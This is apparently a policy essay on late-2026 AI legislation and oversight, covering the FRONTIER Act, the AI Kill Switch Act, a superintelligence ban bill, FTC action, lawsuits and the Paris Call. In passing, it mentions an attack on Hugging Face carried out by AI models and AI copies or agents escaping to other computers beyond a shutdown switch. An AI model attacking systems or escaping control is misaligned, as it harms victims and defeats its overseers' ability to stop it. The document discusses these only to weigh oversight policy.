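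By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and Trahan then began changing it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

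In September, senators including Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" that would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

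This resembles SB 1047's requirement of reasonable care. Government auditors would also have fewer conflicts of interest than auditors hired by a developer. It was a big change for Cruz, who had sponsored the moratorium on state laws a year earlier. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks had stopped. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In late November he hoped for common ground in the next Congress.

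**The AI Kill Switch Act**, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their own systems. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no switch of its own but would send the company an order in proportion to the danger, which might begin with reducing computing power or disabling one capability. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

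Lieu and Moran introduced the bill the same week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have applied to that attack. The bill's emergency powers mostly concern behaviour outside controlled tests, and it covers only systems that outside customers can use. One of the two models in the attack was still in internal testing. An off switch also can't stop a copy that has escaped to someone else's computers, one of the situations where a government would most want to use it.

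Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made different objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough, and that companies would do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. The first point is a good reason to have companies rehearse a shutdown. The second would be stronger if companies had reliably competed on safety without the law, but several published their safety reports late or relaxed their own frameworks when they came close to a threshold.

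**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence and would pause advanced AI until a new department had written rules for it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them, the software engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of current development. The supporters spoke for themselves, and their employers have not endorsed the bill.

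The biggest problem with Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is its definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people use the word for something much stronger. The best models of late 2026 already match skilled people at a lot of programming, mathematics and medical diagnosis, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers products already on sale. The pause would stop stronger models in any case, so the bill could define superintelligence more narrowly and still block them. Without a narrower definition, courts would have to decide which existing systems the new department must destroy.

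Other Democrats want independent testing without a ban. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's plan for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead model testing. Scott Wiener, who will enter the House in January, wants independently verified safety standards with fines. These plans are less detailed than Trahan's bill about who must be tested and when. They may still have the best chance of passing because, according to Representative Sam Liccardo, large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure and third-party audits. That agreement may break down over who picks the auditor.

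### Whose job is safety?

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave two television interviews on September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. He opposed a moratorium, warned about China, and said AI companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Sacks had made the argument more bluntly the night before, telling Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

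Johnson's answer makes some sense, because the companies understand their models better than Congress does and can change a training run overnight. No law stopped Anthropic from slowing down, but Amodei's difficulty was competition from rivals, which Johnson's answer does not address.

In one reply to Johnson, fellow Republican Governor Spencer Cox of Utah also rejected a moratorium but said the federal government needed "a much bigger role". Three days later Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. In December Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that a scandal over Nvidia's chips and China showed why Jensen Huang could not be trusted to police himself. Because Nvidia is not known for frontier models, the scandal is better evidence about export controls than about the safety of those models.

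Johnson was willing to legislate on another issue involving AI companies. In the same week, House leaders scheduled a vote on a bill about who pays for the power lines and substations that data centres need. It had passed its committee 52–0. It helped that the bill only requires state regulators to consider making data centres pay, and that voters can see the cost on their own electricity bills.

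### What the midterms change

In January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will choose which bills get a hearing and a vote, and their committee chairs can subpoena executives and documents without the president's approval. Even if all Senate Democrats vote together, they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required.

A veto would be much harder to overcome, because an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need the support of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate to regulate technology companies, which suggests he would refuse to sign any of the four proposals.

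Some AI-related bills do have majorities that large. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Another route is to attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, as members of both parties were trying to do with restrictions on chip sales to China. Trump vetoed the defence bill in 2020, but Congress overrode the veto.

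Democrats also disagree about how Congress should organise its work on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee on AI. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, he said there was "a perception that we haven't done anything". Cruz said the idea made no sense, and some incoming Democratic chairs in the House were lobbying against a similar panel there because it would take power from their committees. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to investigate incidents quickly and brief Congress on them, but it can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

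Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. The president can't veto state laws, so a deadlock in Washington now leaves the California, New York and Illinois laws in force and lets other states copy them. The companies therefore have a reason to want a federal bill, and Democrats have a reason to hold out for one that lets states do more.

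### Routes that need no new statute

Trump's own administration is already testing his claim that existing powers are adequate. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other companies.

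The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry, which could make some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company tells customers that it tests every model in a certain way and then doesn't, the commission can treat the statement as deception, much as California's attorney general is trying to do in his suit against OpenAI. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can order changes and seek fines if the company breaks the order. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

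Deception law covers only what companies say, so it provides few grounds for action against a developer that promises little. The commission's power over unfair practices is broader, but to use it the commission must show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. That would be hard to prove for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

On November 12, the consumer rights group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The nonprofits cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the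 technology could threaten humanity, and in effect argue that developing it despite those warnings is unfair to the public.

The warnings are awkward for the companies, which can hardly call them uninformed. But the suit faces serious obstacles. A private group that sues under California's unfair competition law must show that the practice cost it money or property, which is difficult for a future disaster. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry. If the nonprofits won mainly because of what executives had said, other executives would learn to say less about the risks.

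People who suffer actual harm can bring ordinary negligence claims, but they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. That can be difficult when an AI agent following a customer's instructions does something that neither the customer nor the developer intended. Two bills, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and one from Trahan, would make such cases easier by creating specific rights to sue over hacking by AI agents.

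Liability also works only if a victim is willing to sue. Hugging Face, the best-known victim so far, was working with OpenAI on the investigation in July and used the attack to argue for open AI development. A company that depends on good relations with the leading developers may prefer to settle quietly, and the public would then learn less than from a mandatory incident report.

### Britain, Paris and the United Nations

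Two weeks before Sanders and Casar announced their ban, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim. It would prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international ban. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, calls it the first such bill in the world. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill.

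ControlAI wrote the bill, so Miotti has an incentive to stress its momentum. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless the government gives them time, and 70 is a small share of the more than 1,400 members of Parliament's two houses. If the bill passed, it would matter beyond Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google could move the work elsewhere, so the international half of the bill is more important. Miotti proposes that a coalition of countries ban superintelligence at home and use Western control over advanced chips to check that nobody else builds it. This would need the United States to take part, since most of the leading developers and chip designers are there.

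Governments have so far agreed on much less. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

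The Paris Call is in some ways weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included a deadline and a promise to stop. Several companies missed that deadline, and outsiders could point this out, but the Paris Call sets no deadline. Its most useful part is the shared warnings, since a flaw that lets one company's agents escape may well exist at another. The signatories could show that they are serious about sharing warnings by publishing how many they send.

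On November 23, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres cannot make any country take part. A framework would also need to establish how inspectors would get into American and Chinese data centres. The Paris Call avoided that question, and neither government has agreed to admit inspectors.
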